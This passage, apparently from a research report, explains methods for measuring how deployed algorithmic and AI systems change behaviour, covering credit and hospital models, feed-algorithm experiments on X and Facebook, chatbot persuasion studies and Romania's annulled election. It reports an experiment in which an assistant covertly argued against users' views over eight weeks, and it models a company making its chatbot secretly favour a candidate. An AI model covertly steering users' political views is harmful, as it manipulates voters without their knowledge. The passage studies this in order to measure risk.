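Organisations also need to know whether a system's influence is changing over time. Data scientists call a change in how outcomes relate to people's features *drift*. Both a recession and the system's forecasts can cause it. The coin-toss test described earlier can detect drift caused by forecasts, but it needs an experiment.

A routine model update offers another way to separate the effect of a forecast from other causes of the outcome. Suppose a bank replaces its credit model in June. It runs both models on everyone who borrowed before or after the change, then groups borrowers by whether the new model gives them the same risk forecast as the old one or a higher one. After the change, the default rate rises from 10% to 12% in the group with unchanged forecasts and from 15% to 20% in the group with higher forecasts. Difference-in-differences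 attributes two points of the second group's five-point rise to outside causes and the other three to the new forecasts, perhaps because they led to higher interest rates. This would be wrong if a recession had increased defaults more among riskier borrowers.

Hospitals have an additional problem because staff treat the patients a model flags. Feng and colleagues recommend monitoring how accurate a model would be under a specified treatment. For their readmission model, this could mean measuring the share of flagged patients who would return to hospital if they had no follow-up appointment. But the untreated patients in ordinary records are usually the less worrying ones.

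Weighting can correct for this. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, of whom 50 are severely ill and 50 mildly ill. Without a follow-up appointment, 60% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones would return, or 40% overall. Doctors arrange appointments for 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. That leaves 10 severe and 40 mild cases without an appointment, and 6 + 8 = 14 of these 50 patients return, or 28%. To correct the figure, the hospital divides each number by the share of such patients who went without an appointment:

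(6/0.2 + 8/0.8)/100 = 40%.

The correction works only if the hospital has recorded everything that affects both the doctors' decisions and the patients' risk. It also needs some untreated patients of each kind. If doctors gave every severe case an appointment, the overlap problem would arise again, and no weighting could show what would have happened to those patients without an appointment.

Feng and colleagues compare three standards that a hospital could monitor. The simplest requires the model's average accuracy to stay above a set level. This is easy to explain but can take a long time to reveal a problem. A stricter standard applies the same test to each group of patients. The strictest requires that no forecast be much more extreme than the patient's true risk. It can reveal problems sooner, but it may trigger an alarm over a very small group, or over a model that was never well calibrated.

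Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024) show in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* that an organisation can't learn what would have happened without its system from outcomes recorded only while the system was in use. Another variable can make this possible if the organisation recorded it both before and after the launch and the system affects outcomes only through it. The earlier correction based on treatment records worked this way, but it took the treatment's effect from a clinical trial. Without a trial, the organisation has to estimate that effect from its own records.

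In a school, that variable might be tuition. Suppose 60% of pupils receive tuition after the school introduces its flags, up from 20% before. Under the flags, 40% of pupils with tuition fail, compared with 70% of pupils without it, a difference of 30 percentage points. The flags therefore reduced the failure rate by 0.4 × 30 = 12 percentage points. This estimate would be wrong if keener pupils were more likely to take up tuition and nobody had recorded how keen they were.

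Retraining makes these estimates less certain than they appear. If chance makes one version of a score too high, people respond to it, and their response affects the data for the next version. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, show that the error in each version combines new sampling error with error carried over from earlier versions. In the simplest case, a fixed share β of each error carries over to the next version. After many updates, the true standard error is then

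1/√(1 − β²)

times the usual one. In the earlier hospital example, where the score settled at 35.7%, β was −0.4, so the standard error would be only 9% larger. With a β of 0.9 or −0.9, it would be 2.3 times as large, and what looked like a 95% confidence interval would contain the stable score only about 61% of the time. Gao and colleagues correct for this by slightly varying the model in use to measure how strongly the data respond.

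### Effects that these designs miss

Comparing people just above and below a cut-off provides little information about people far from it. The Wisconsin estimates apply to pupils whose forecast chance of graduating was about 75% or 80%. A pupil with a 30% chance might benefit more from a high-risk label, or might need more help than any label would bring. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues warn that conclusions become less reliable the further a new model's forecasts are from those in the data, and they recommend changing models in small steps.

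Like short holdouts, outages and bans miss effects that build up slowly. But when a comparison runs for several years, many other things can cause two countries, or two words, to diverge.

Cultural influence is especially hard to trace once AI systems lose their distinctive habits. When Yakura and colleagues asked models to revise scientific abstracts, GPT-3.5 increased the odds that an abstract contained "delve" about 380-fold, and GPT-4o about 40-fold. GPT-5 made the word slightly less common than in the human originals. The researchers could measure ChatGPT's influence on speech partly because, for about 18 months, millions of people used a single model with a recognizable vocabulary. People now use many models, and any influence on how they reason or what they value may not show up in a single word.

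If a system launched worldwide makes people everywhere five percentage points more likely to hold some opinion, every comparison between countries will show no effect. Heavy users can still be compared with light users, but people choose how much to use a system, often for reasons related to their opinions. A staggered launch, like the gradual arrival of a cable news channel, avoids this problem while some places still lack the system. Change.org's eleven-week delay was long enough to detect a change in how people wrote petitions, but not an effect that takes years to develop.

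## Feeds, search results and news: what media-effects experiments show

Voters can't say how they would have voted if they had never watched a news channel, so media researchers have spent decades developing ways to measure influence that people don't report. Some studies follow whole countries through several elections. The newest examine AI systems directly, since machine-learning models choose and order the posts in most social media feeds.

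The earliest studies relied on surveys. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009) describes how researchers in the 1940s and 1950s tracked American voters through presidential campaigns. Very few switched parties, and most ended up more convinced of the views they had started with. For decades, the consensus was that political communication had "minimal effects". But a survey of people who have all heard a campaign can't show how their views would have changed without it. If the campaign stopped a wavering voter from switching parties, the survey would show no change for that voter.

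### The persuasion rate

Later researchers compared people who received a message with similar people who didn't. To summarise the results, many of them use the *persuasion rate*, which is the share of people who changed their behaviour among those who received the message and weren't already going to do what it asked:

f = (y₁ − y₀) / [(e₁ − e₀)(1 − b)].

Here y₁ and y₀ are the shares of the target and control groups who do what the message asks, b is the share who would have done so without any message, and e₁ and e₀ are the shares of the two groups who receive the message.

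DellaVigna and Gentzkow give the example of a campaign that mails people reminders to vote. Turnout is just one percentage point higher in the target group than in the control group, but only 10% of the target group received a reminder, and 80% of people would have voted anyway. The persuasion rate is therefore 0.01/(0.1 × 0.2), or 50%.

*Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2018) points out that this formula doesn't generally give the persuasion rate of any actual group, because it combines the message's effect on its recipients with everyone's prior behaviour. In the example, the reminder changed the behaviour of 10% of its recipients. If 20% of the recipients would otherwise have stayed at home, it persuaded half of them. If the campaign happened to reach people who vote less, and 50% of them would have stayed at home, it persuaded only a fifth. The formula gives 50% in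 both cases. With an overall turnout of 95%, it would give 200%.

Jun and Lee also derive a minimum that doesn't require knowing who received the message:

minimum persuasion rate = (y₁ − y₀) / (1 − y₀).

In the example, the minimum is 0.01/0.2, or 5%. It assumes that the message puts no one off voting, and it applies to the whole population, including people the campaign didn't reach. The turnout figures alone can't rule out a rate as high as 100%.

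Measuring what share of the observed outcomes a message caused requires a different denominator. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) calls the usual measure the forward rate and adds a backward rate, which divides by the number of exposed people who did what the message asked. If 100 people receive a reminder to vote, and 80 would have voted anyway while 10 vote because of it, the forward rate is 10 out of the 20 who would not otherwise have voted, or 50%. The backward rate is 10 out of the 90 who voted, or 11%. A very persuasive message can therefore have caused only a small share of the outcomes that match it.

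### The arrival of Fox News

The best-known study of this kind is DellaVigna and Kaplan's *The Fox News Effect* (2007). Fox News, a conservative television channel, launched in October 1996 and was available on cable in about 20% of American towns by November 2000. Neighbouring towns often got it in different years, depending on when their cable companies reached a deal with the channel.

Between 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with Fox News than in similar towns without it, in a sample of 9,256 towns. Before the channel existed, the towns that later got it had not been moving towards the Republicans any faster than the others. The Republican share rose about 3.5 points across the whole sample, so anyone who looked only at the towns with Fox News would have greatly overestimated the channel's influence.

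The persuasion rate depends on who counts as a viewer. If viewers are people who remembered watching the channel in the past week, Fox News persuaded 3% to 8% of those who weren't already voting Republican to do so. If viewers are people whose viewing diaries recorded at least one full half-hour, the rate is 11% to 28%. The effect on votes is the same in both calculations, but under the stricter definition it is divided among fewer people.

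*Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) found that nearly 40% of the places in the original control group had Fox News in 2000. With more accurate data, the estimated effect fell to between 0.26 and 0.36 points. Random errors of this kind would normally make an effect look smaller, so the original errors may not have been random.

By 2008 almost every cable subscriber could watch Fox News, so researchers could no longer compare towns with and without it. Martin and Yurukoglu instead used its channel number, because people watch a channel more when its number is low. A typical difference in channel number added about 2.5 minutes of viewing a week, which raised the Republican vote by 0.3 points among the people whose viewing it changed. The local cable number didn't predict how much satellite subscribers in the same area, who all had the same national channel list, watched Fox News.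 This suggests that cable companies hadn't simply given it low numbers where it was already popular.

Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model of how viewing and political views influence each other. In this model, removing Fox News would have lowered the Republican vote by 0.46 points in 2000 and 6.34 points in 2008. The 2008 figure is much less certain because it depends on the model's assumptions about how viewers' opinions develop over several years.

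### Switching a feed algorithm on and off

In 2023, users of X, formerly Twitter, could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed reordered those posts, hid some and added posts from other accounts. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to run an experiment without X's help, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They randomly assigned active American users to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

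Before the experiment, 76% of these people used X's algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of switching the algorithm on for chronological-feed users and of switching it off for algorithmic-feed users.

| After seven weeks | Chronological throughout | Switched to algorithmic | Algorithmic throughout | Switched to chronological |
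|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritise issues important to Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Unfavourable to Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on raised the priority that people gave to Republican issues, such as immigration and crime, by 4.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.7). It also raised the share who considered the Trump investigations unacceptable by 5.5 points (0.8 to 10.2). Switching it off had no significant effect on any of these measures. Neither change affected which party people supported or how much they disliked the other party.

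If the algorithm made nobody more favourable to the investigations, Jun and Lee's formula implies that it persuaded at least 7% of the people who would otherwise not have considered them unacceptable. The corresponding backward rate, the share of people holding this view after switching to the algorithm who held it because of the switch, is about 22%.

The accounts that people followed help explain why switching the algorithm off did so little. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their feeds. The algorithmic feed contained 58% fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological feed, 27% more from political activists, and more conservative posts. People who switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts then also appear in the chronological feed. By the end, their chronological feeds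 would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who never switched, so going back would not have restored the feed they had before.

The researchers conclude that long-term users of the algorithm were in the same position when it was switched off, because they kept following the accounts it had led them to. This is plausible, but the study didn't observe how those users had come to follow their accounts.

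### Why removal does not recreate the world without the system

Suppose a share p of a system's effect remains after people stop using it. Then

effect of switching off = −(1 − p) × effect of switching on.

Let p be the share of a system's effect that remains after the system is switched off. If p is 1, switching it off changes nothing, however large the original effect was. On X, switching the algorithm on moved a combined index of political attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off moved the index by 0.02 in the same direction, which is not significantly different from zero. About three-quarters of the participants were in the switching-off experiment, so it would almost certainly have detected a full reversal. This suggests that p was close to 1, at least over seven weeks.

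The formula assumes that both groups of users respond to the algorithm in the same way, but people had chosen their own feeds before the experiment. Those on the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for these differences didn't remove the contrast between the effects of switching the algorithm on and off. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a stronger desire for control among people who had rejected the default, could still explain the contrast. Some of the chronological users had probably also tried the algorithmic feed before, so their views may differ from those of people who had never seen it.

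Meta's experiments during the 2020 American election could only measure the effect of removing a platform feature. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* lists reduced polarization among the effects the researchers hypothesized. The switch substantially altered what people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their polarization or political attitudes.

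Another experiment in the same project, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, removed political adverts from people's feeds for six weeks before the election. It found no detectable effects on turnout, opinions of the candidates or several other outcomes. It didn't test the effect of adverts people had seen earlier. Parties also aimed most presidential adverts at their own supporters, few of whom needed persuading.

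The X experiment shows why we can't conclude from the Meta results, as many readers did, that feed algorithms have little political influence. If Facebook's algorithm had already shaped which pages people followed and what they believed, it would have influenced both groups before the Meta experiment began, and comparing them would have measured only the algorithm's additional effect during the study.

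The results may also differ because the experiments took place on different platforms, three years apart, and X had a new owner by 2023. Facebook's algorithm may never have favoured one side in the way X's did. Polarization didn't change in either study, and the effects on X appeared mainly in opinions about current events and policy. None of this explains the contrast within the X experiment, where both switches took place on the same platform in the same weeks.

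Changes to Facebook during the study also complicate the results. UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* explains that Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not censor the findings. But Meta still controlled the platform, and critics later pointed out that it had made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to the feed during the experiment, which the published paper didn't report. The control group was therefore using an unusual version of the algorithm. If the changes made it milder than normal, the experiment would have underestimated the difference between the usual algorithm and a chronological feed.

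Experiments that remove people from a platform fit the followed-accounts explanation, because leaving also cuts people off from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarization. In a similar experiment in 2020, deactivation lowered reported support for Trump, but the result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

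To find out whether Facebook's algorithm has a lasting effect, researchers would need to switch it on for people who had not been using it, most obviously new users. Twitter's holdout, which assigns new accounts at random, has a suitable design, but the published study used it to measure the reach of politicians' posts, not what users believed.

### How much a platform could change

The X experiment measured the effect of one particular algorithm. A regulator may also want to know how much a company could change people's behaviour if it tried, which is what performative power, mentioned earlier, measures. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, write it as

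P = the maximum, over all actions f open to the company, of the average of dist(z, z_f),

where z is a person's data under the current system, z_f is what the data would be if the company took action f, and dist is the size of the difference. The average uses the size of each person's change and ignores its direction, so opposite changes don't cancel out.

P is the maximum effect across all the actions a company might take, so measuring the effect of any one action gives a lower bound on P without testing the others. Hardt and colleagues illustrate this with a search engine that scores adverts and places the highest-scoring one at the top. A small change to the scores can swap the top two adverts for every user. The clicks that the original top advert loses measure how much the company can influence users through this change alone.

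An earlier study of search advertising estimated this loss by comparing adverts whose scores were almost equal. Moving an advert from second place to first gained it 0.0048 clicks per impression, or about five extra clicks for every 1,000 times it appeared. This is a 21% increase on the average click rate in second place, which was about 0.0233. Performative power in this setting is therefore at least 0.0048. The true figure could be much higher, since the company could also move an advert further down or remove it.

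To apply the estimate to all users at once, Hardt and colleagues assume that one person's adverts don't affect another person's clicks. That assumption is reasonable for search adverts but less so for a social media feed, where people share what they see. A high value doesn't show that a company has harmed anyone, because moving a better result to the top would change people's clicks too.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe an experiment on ordinary search results in which consistently moving the top result down reduced its traffic by as much as 66%. They apply this figure to a hypothetical shopping site in which 80% of search traffic comes from Google, 70% of those visits occur when the site is one of the top two results, and the average loss from moving it down is four-fifths of 66%. Google could then remove about 30% of the site's search traffic (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66) just by moving the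 site down.

### Experiments that need no permission

The researchers in that search experiment used a browser extension, a small program that participants install, to change web pages before participants saw them. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) explains how to run similar experiments on social media. The extension intercepts the posts that the platform sends, scores them and displays them in a new order. It can also remove posts, edit them or add survey questions. The platform doesn't have to cooperate, and the researchers can record exactly what each person saw.

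Piccardi and colleagues tested the method on X with 1,256 people over ten days before the 2024 American presidential election. A language model scored political posts for anti-democratic content, and the extension moved high-scoring posts up for some participants and down for others. Compared with the control group, people who saw fewer of these posts became less hostile towards the other party, and those who saw more became more hostile.

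This shows that reducing exposure can have an effect even among existing users. The extension could move down a hostile post from an account the user already followed, whereas switching to a chronological feed leaves such posts in place. Reducing a particular kind of content may therefore be a more informative way to measure its influence than switching off the whole algorithm.

An extension can usually rearrange only the posts that the platform has selected. If the platform has chosen posts that provoke strong reactions, reordering them won't show what users would have seen under a different method of selection. Researchers can insert other posts, but they have to find or create them. An extension also changes feeds only for people who agree to install it, so it can't show what would happen if a platform changed everybody's feed at once and people began to influence one another.

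## From changed minds to election results

Most persuasion experiments end with a survey, whereas an election ends with a count of votes. For a chatbot to change that count, people have to use it and encounter its argument, the argument has to move them, the change has to last until polling day, and they have to vote accordingly. If the argument wins votes from one candidate for another,

change in margin = 2 × R × E × S × P × B.

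R is the share of voters who use the chatbot, and E is the share of those users who encounter its argument. S is the average shift in vote intention among those who encounter it, in percentage points. P is the share of that shift that lasts until polling day, and B is the share of the lasting shift that turns into votes. The 2 is there because a vote that moves between two candidates lowers one candidate's total and raises the other's.

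### Who asks a chatbot about an election

*Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey from mid-October 2026, three weeks before the American midterm elections. About half of adults used chatbots, but only 8% used them for election information. Of that 8%, 40%, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). Adults under 50 were almost three times as likely as older adults to use chatbots for election information.

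Use seems much lower in conversation logs. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found that politics made up about half a percent of American conversations with Claude in April and May 2026, and that only 3% of those ended in advice or a recommendation. Elections increased the political share, which rose by about 20% in eight states with May primaries relative to 22 states that voted later. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for late September, when requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01% of conversations.

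The surveys and the logs can be consistent, because the share of people who ask for a recommendation can be much larger than the share of conversations in which someone asks. Most voters need to ask only once, so if users ask in 0.01% of conversations and the average user has 100 conversations a month, about one user in 100 asks that month.

Some voters interviewed for NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) relied on chatbots mainly for local races with little news coverage. One man in West Virginia spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT, which declined to tell him how to vote but compared the candidates using criteria he chose. Rafael Batista, who studies the behavioural effects of AI, warned that such voters may come away more confident without having learned much. That confidence might not change whom they vote for, but it could make them more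 likely to vote.

A chatbot can also affect the vote count without persuading anybody. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises an NPR report on a study of seven chatbots. In October, 5.9% of their answers about voting logistics contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. About 3.2% of adults asked chatbots about voting logistics. If each asked one question, about 1,900 in every million adults would have received a misleading answer. Nobody knows how many of them failed to vote as a result, and their absence would change the margin only if more of those who didn't vote favoured one side. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

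### How far one conversation moves opinion

Two papers published in *Nature* and *Science* in December 2025 measured how much people were persuaded by chatbot conversations that researchers had assigned. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* describes both. In the *Nature* experiment, more than 2,000 Americans rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100, before and after talking to a chatbot that argued for one of them. Their ratings moved a couple of points towards the chatbot's candidate, more than campaign adverts usually achieve. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, and largest among 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelics.

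A two-point move on such a scale isn't the same as a two-point change in votes. Someone who goes from 20 to 22 still prefers the same candidate. The effect on votes depends on how many voters are close enough to the midpoint to cross it.

The *Science* paper examined what makes a chatbot persuasive, in a study of nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training and instructing the model to present evidence helped most, and chatbots that made more factual claims were more persuasive. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the chatbots that supplied the most information also supplied the most misinformation. In the *Science* study, having more information about the user helped only slightly. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive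 than a generic one.

These experiments compare a persuasive conversation with an unrelated one, but during a real campaign the alternative may be another persuasive message. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared a chatbot with a video of a human advocate in an experiment on immigration policy with 5,198 people, and found no detectable difference between their effects. If a chatbot only replaces such a video, it may not change the election result.

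### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

People in these experiments had to talk about politics with a chatbot set up to persuade them. Velez and colleagues tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a general assistant, recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. After that, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the topic could come up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified assistant, and one of these groups also had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

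The covert assistant had few opportunities to mention basic income, and after five weeks only a third of its users had seen it do so. The researchers then gave all three groups an economics news story and suggested topics for conversation, which raised the share to 60% by the end of the study.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
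| Shift in a hypothetical vote | 1 point | 21 points |
| 95% confidence interval for the vote shift | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |

The covert figures measure the effect of assignment, so they include people who never saw the argument. Among those who finished the study, assignment raised the share who saw it by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations for people who saw the argument because of their assignment, which is a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Low exposure therefore explains a factor of about two in the tenfold difference, and the weaker message explains the remaining factor of five. The covert assistant's remarks on basic income had a median length of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

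A company that wanted a larger effect could have its assistant argue more often or more forcefully, but users would be more likely to notice. Even with this restrained version, users were slightly more likely than the control group to call the assistant biased and less willing to keep using it.

### How long the change lasts

According to Scientific American, many participants in the *Nature* experiment still felt persuaded a month later. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the assistant. A version that argued in favour of social media moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. That suggests 60% of the effect persisted, but the confidence interval for the later figure runs from about 0.02 to 0.18, so the effect may have faded almost entirely or not at all.

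Repetition didn't make up for the fading. In weekly surveys during the covert campaign, the effect showed no clear growth.

### From opinions to actions

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, measured what people did after talking to a chatbot. Their two experiments collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 people in Britain. Chatbots tried to persuade participants to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address on a separate website. The conversations lasted about seven minutes and raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. They also raised donations to the organisations behind the petitions.

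The chatbot versions that changed the most minds did not produce the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05, but the 95% confidence interval was roughly −0.5 to 0.5, so a moderate relationship remains possible. Clearer evidence comes from a comparison of eight strategies, in which filling the conversation with information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst way to obtain signatures.

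Effects on attitudes were concentrated among people who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, while effects on signing were concentrated among those who had. A chatbot can therefore get supporters to act without changing their opinion. The formula for the margin misses this because it counts only voters who switch. A more complete version is

change in margin = 2 × (net votes switched) + (net votes added by turnout).

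Signing a petition online just after talking about it is much easier than voting weeks later, so we can't assume that a chatbot would raise turnout by 13 or 20 points. Researchers could measure its effect on turnout directly, because American states record who voted, though not for whom.

### From a conversation to the margin

Suppose a company makes a popular chatbot favour one candidate in a state with a million voters. The chatbot argues for that candidate only when users ask for help choosing. The table gives a central value for each factor and shows how the result changes when that factor alone varies.

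| Factor | Central value | Range | Change in margin (votes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R: voters who use this chatbot | 25% | 10% to 40% | 72 to 288 |
| E: users who ask for help in choosing | 6% | 3% to 15% | 90 to 450 |
| S: shift in vote intention | 2 points | 2 to 21 points | 180 to 1,890 |
| P: share that lasts | 60% | 30% to 100% | 90 to 300 |
| B: share that turns into votes | 50% | 25% to 100% | 90 to 360 |

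With the central values, the margin changes by 2 × 0.25 × 0.06 × 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.018 points, or 180 votes. R is based on the assumption that half of all chatbot users use this one. E comes from the Pew survey, in which 15% of chatbot users sought election information and 40% of those wanted help in choosing. One end of the range for S comes from the presidential experiment, with its scale treated as if it measured votes, and the other comes from the open conversation about basic income. P comes from the social media test. The value of B and the remaining ranges are guesses.

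The size of the persuasive effect, S, is the most uncertain factor. The company could narrow down R and E from its own records, but it would have to measure S in the race itself or a very similar one. B has the least evidence behind it, but it can at most double the central result. The change is nine votes if every factor is at the bottom of its range and about 25,000 if every factor is at the top.

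The factors also depend on one another. Covert persuasion reaches more users but moves each of them less, so it would be wrong to combine its reach with the 21-point effect of an open conversation. For a covert campaign that continues until polling day, the experiment's one-point shift already combines E and S, and P is 100%. If R and B keep their central values, the margin changes by 2 × 0.25 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25 points, or 2,500 votes. This is about 14 times the effect of the open version because the covert campaign reaches many more people.

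### Why this cannot settle a close election

The one-point shift behind the 2,500 votes has a confidence interval of −1.6 to 3.7 points. By the same calculation, the covert campaign could have lost its candidate 4,000 votes or gained 9,250. If the candidate won the state by 2,000 votes, we can't tell from the experiment whether the chatbot decided the result, made no difference or nearly made the candidate lose.

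An experiment would need about 930,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a vote shift of 0.2 points. In this one, 2,566 completed the final survey. The attitude measure is more precise because it averages three questions and uses the whole of a five-point scale, but researchers would still have to convert attitudes into votes. The experiment therefore supports the conclusion that covert persuasion of this kind has a small average effect, but not that the effect is too small to matter. Velez and colleagues say that effects of this size could matter in a close election.

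Basic income also differs from most things on a ballot. Velez and colleagues chose it because few Americans have firm opinions about it and because it fits naturally into conversations about work and money. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on their platform, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. They expect smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election. The experiment may be a better guide to local races and ballot measures. Voters also start with little information about these, and NPR reports that some already use chatbots for help.

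Other features of the experiment may have made the effect smaller than a determined company could achieve. The researchers changed only the assistant's instructions, whereas a company could train the model to persuade. Participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material. But they were paid to have at least ten conversations a week, which gave the assistant more chances to persuade them than it would normally get.

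### When a forecast changes the vote

A forecast can affect an election even if it contains no advocacy, either through the bandwagon and underdog effects described earlier or by leading some people to think their vote isn't needed.

Forecasts given as a probability of winning can make a race look more one-sided than it is. Suppose polls give a candidate 52% of the vote in a two-way race, with a standard error of two points. The candidate's chance of winning is about 84%, and a reader who mistakes that for a vote share will expect a landslide. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) found in experiments that such forecasts confused many people, made them more certain of the result and reduced voting. The voting took place in a game with small financial stakes, so the experiment shows that forecasts can reduce voting in the game but doesn't measure how many people would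 stay at home in a real election.

Evidence from real elections is mixed. In *One in a Million*, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020) showed American voters different polls before elections for governor. The polls changed people's beliefs about how close the race was but had little or no effect on turnout. *Exit polls, turnout, and bandwagon voting* (Morton, Muller and colleagues, 2015) studied French overseas territories that used to vote after exit polls from the mainland had come out. Knowing those results lowered turnout by more than ten percentage points and increased support for the expected winner. But these voters knew the election was practically over, so an ordinary forecast would probably have a much weaker effect.

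Even a weak effect can matter because forecasts reach so many people. Suppose a candidate expects to win a state by 520,000 votes to 480,000, but one in 100 of the candidate's supporters stays home because victory looks certain. The lead falls by 5,200 votes, about twice the central estimate for the covert chatbot.

A chatbot that advises people on tactical voting combines a forecast with a recommendation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Democratic voter in Los Angeles who wanted to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt from finishing in the top two of the mayoral primary. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, instead of a councillor, Nithya Raman. Pratt lost, as the voter had hoped, and Bass and Raman advanced. The result would almost certainly have been the same whichever of the two women the voter chose.

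The same advice could have backfired if many people had followed it. Suppose Bass was heading for 35% of the vote, Raman for 31% and Pratt for 29%. If three in every 100 voters had switched from Raman to Bass, Raman would have fallen to 28% and Pratt would have advanced. A human adviser can ignore this problem because few people hear the advice, but a chatbot may give similar answers to thousands of voters. To measure the effect, a company could leave the forecast out of a random sample of its answers and compare how those users voted with how users who saw the forecast voted. It would have to rely on users' own reports of how they voted, because the ballot is secret.

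### Romania's annulled election

On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with 22.9% of the vote. Polls a few weeks earlier had put him below 10%, and he had declared no campaign spending. The Constitutional Court confirmed the result after a recount. On 4 December the president declassified intelligence reports on the campaign, and two days later, when Romanians abroad had already begun voting in the run-off, the court annulled the election.

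The reports contained substantial evidence of a coordinated campaign. They described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become highly active in the two weeks before the vote, and one TikTok user who had paid about $381,000 to others who promoted Georgescu. They noted similarities with Russian operations elsewhere but contained little direct proof that Russia was responsible. Later that month, the Romanian news site Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, one of the governing parties, had paid for a TikTok campaign that ended up helping Georgescu.

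The reports provided much less evidence that the campaign had changed the result. The campaign could explain Georgescu's sudden rise, but he may also have attracted voters who were angry with the governing parties and whom the polls had missed. He finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the third-placed candidate, Marcel Ciolacu. If the
people the campaign won over would otherwise not have voted, it would have needed to supply about one in six of Georgescu's votes to put him in the run-off. If some would have voted for Ciolacu, a smaller share would have been enough. Elena Lasconi beat Ciolacu to second place by only 2,740 votes, so even a tiny effect on either candidate's vote could have changed who faced Georgescu.

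The court's main argument didn't depend on counting those votes. It held that undeclared funding and the opaque use of digital technology and AI had misled voters and given one candidate an unfair advantage. Defenders of the decision can reasonably say that a court doesn't need to prove that such violations changed the result, and that this proof might never come, and certainly not before the run-off.

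Critics replied that the court had cancelled millions of valid votes on thin evidence. Lasconi called the decision illegal and immoral, although she had been due to face Georgescu in the run-off. The US vice-president, JD Vance, said it rested on the flimsy suspicions of an intelligence agency. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, did not rule on the facts of the case. It said in a January 2025 report that courts should annul elections only in exceptional circumstances, when violations may have affected the result, and should not rely on classified intelligence alone. Under that standard, courts do not need proof that the result would have been different, but they do need evidence of how large the effect was, as well as evidence that a campaign existed.

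The authorities barred Georgescu from the May 2025 rerun. George Simion, a nationalist who had supported him, won 41% in the first round and then lost the run-off to Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest. Neither result shows how Romanians would have voted in November without the TikTok campaign, because the candidates were different and the annulment had become a reason to vote for or against Simion.

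## How much of a single outcome can be attributed to the system

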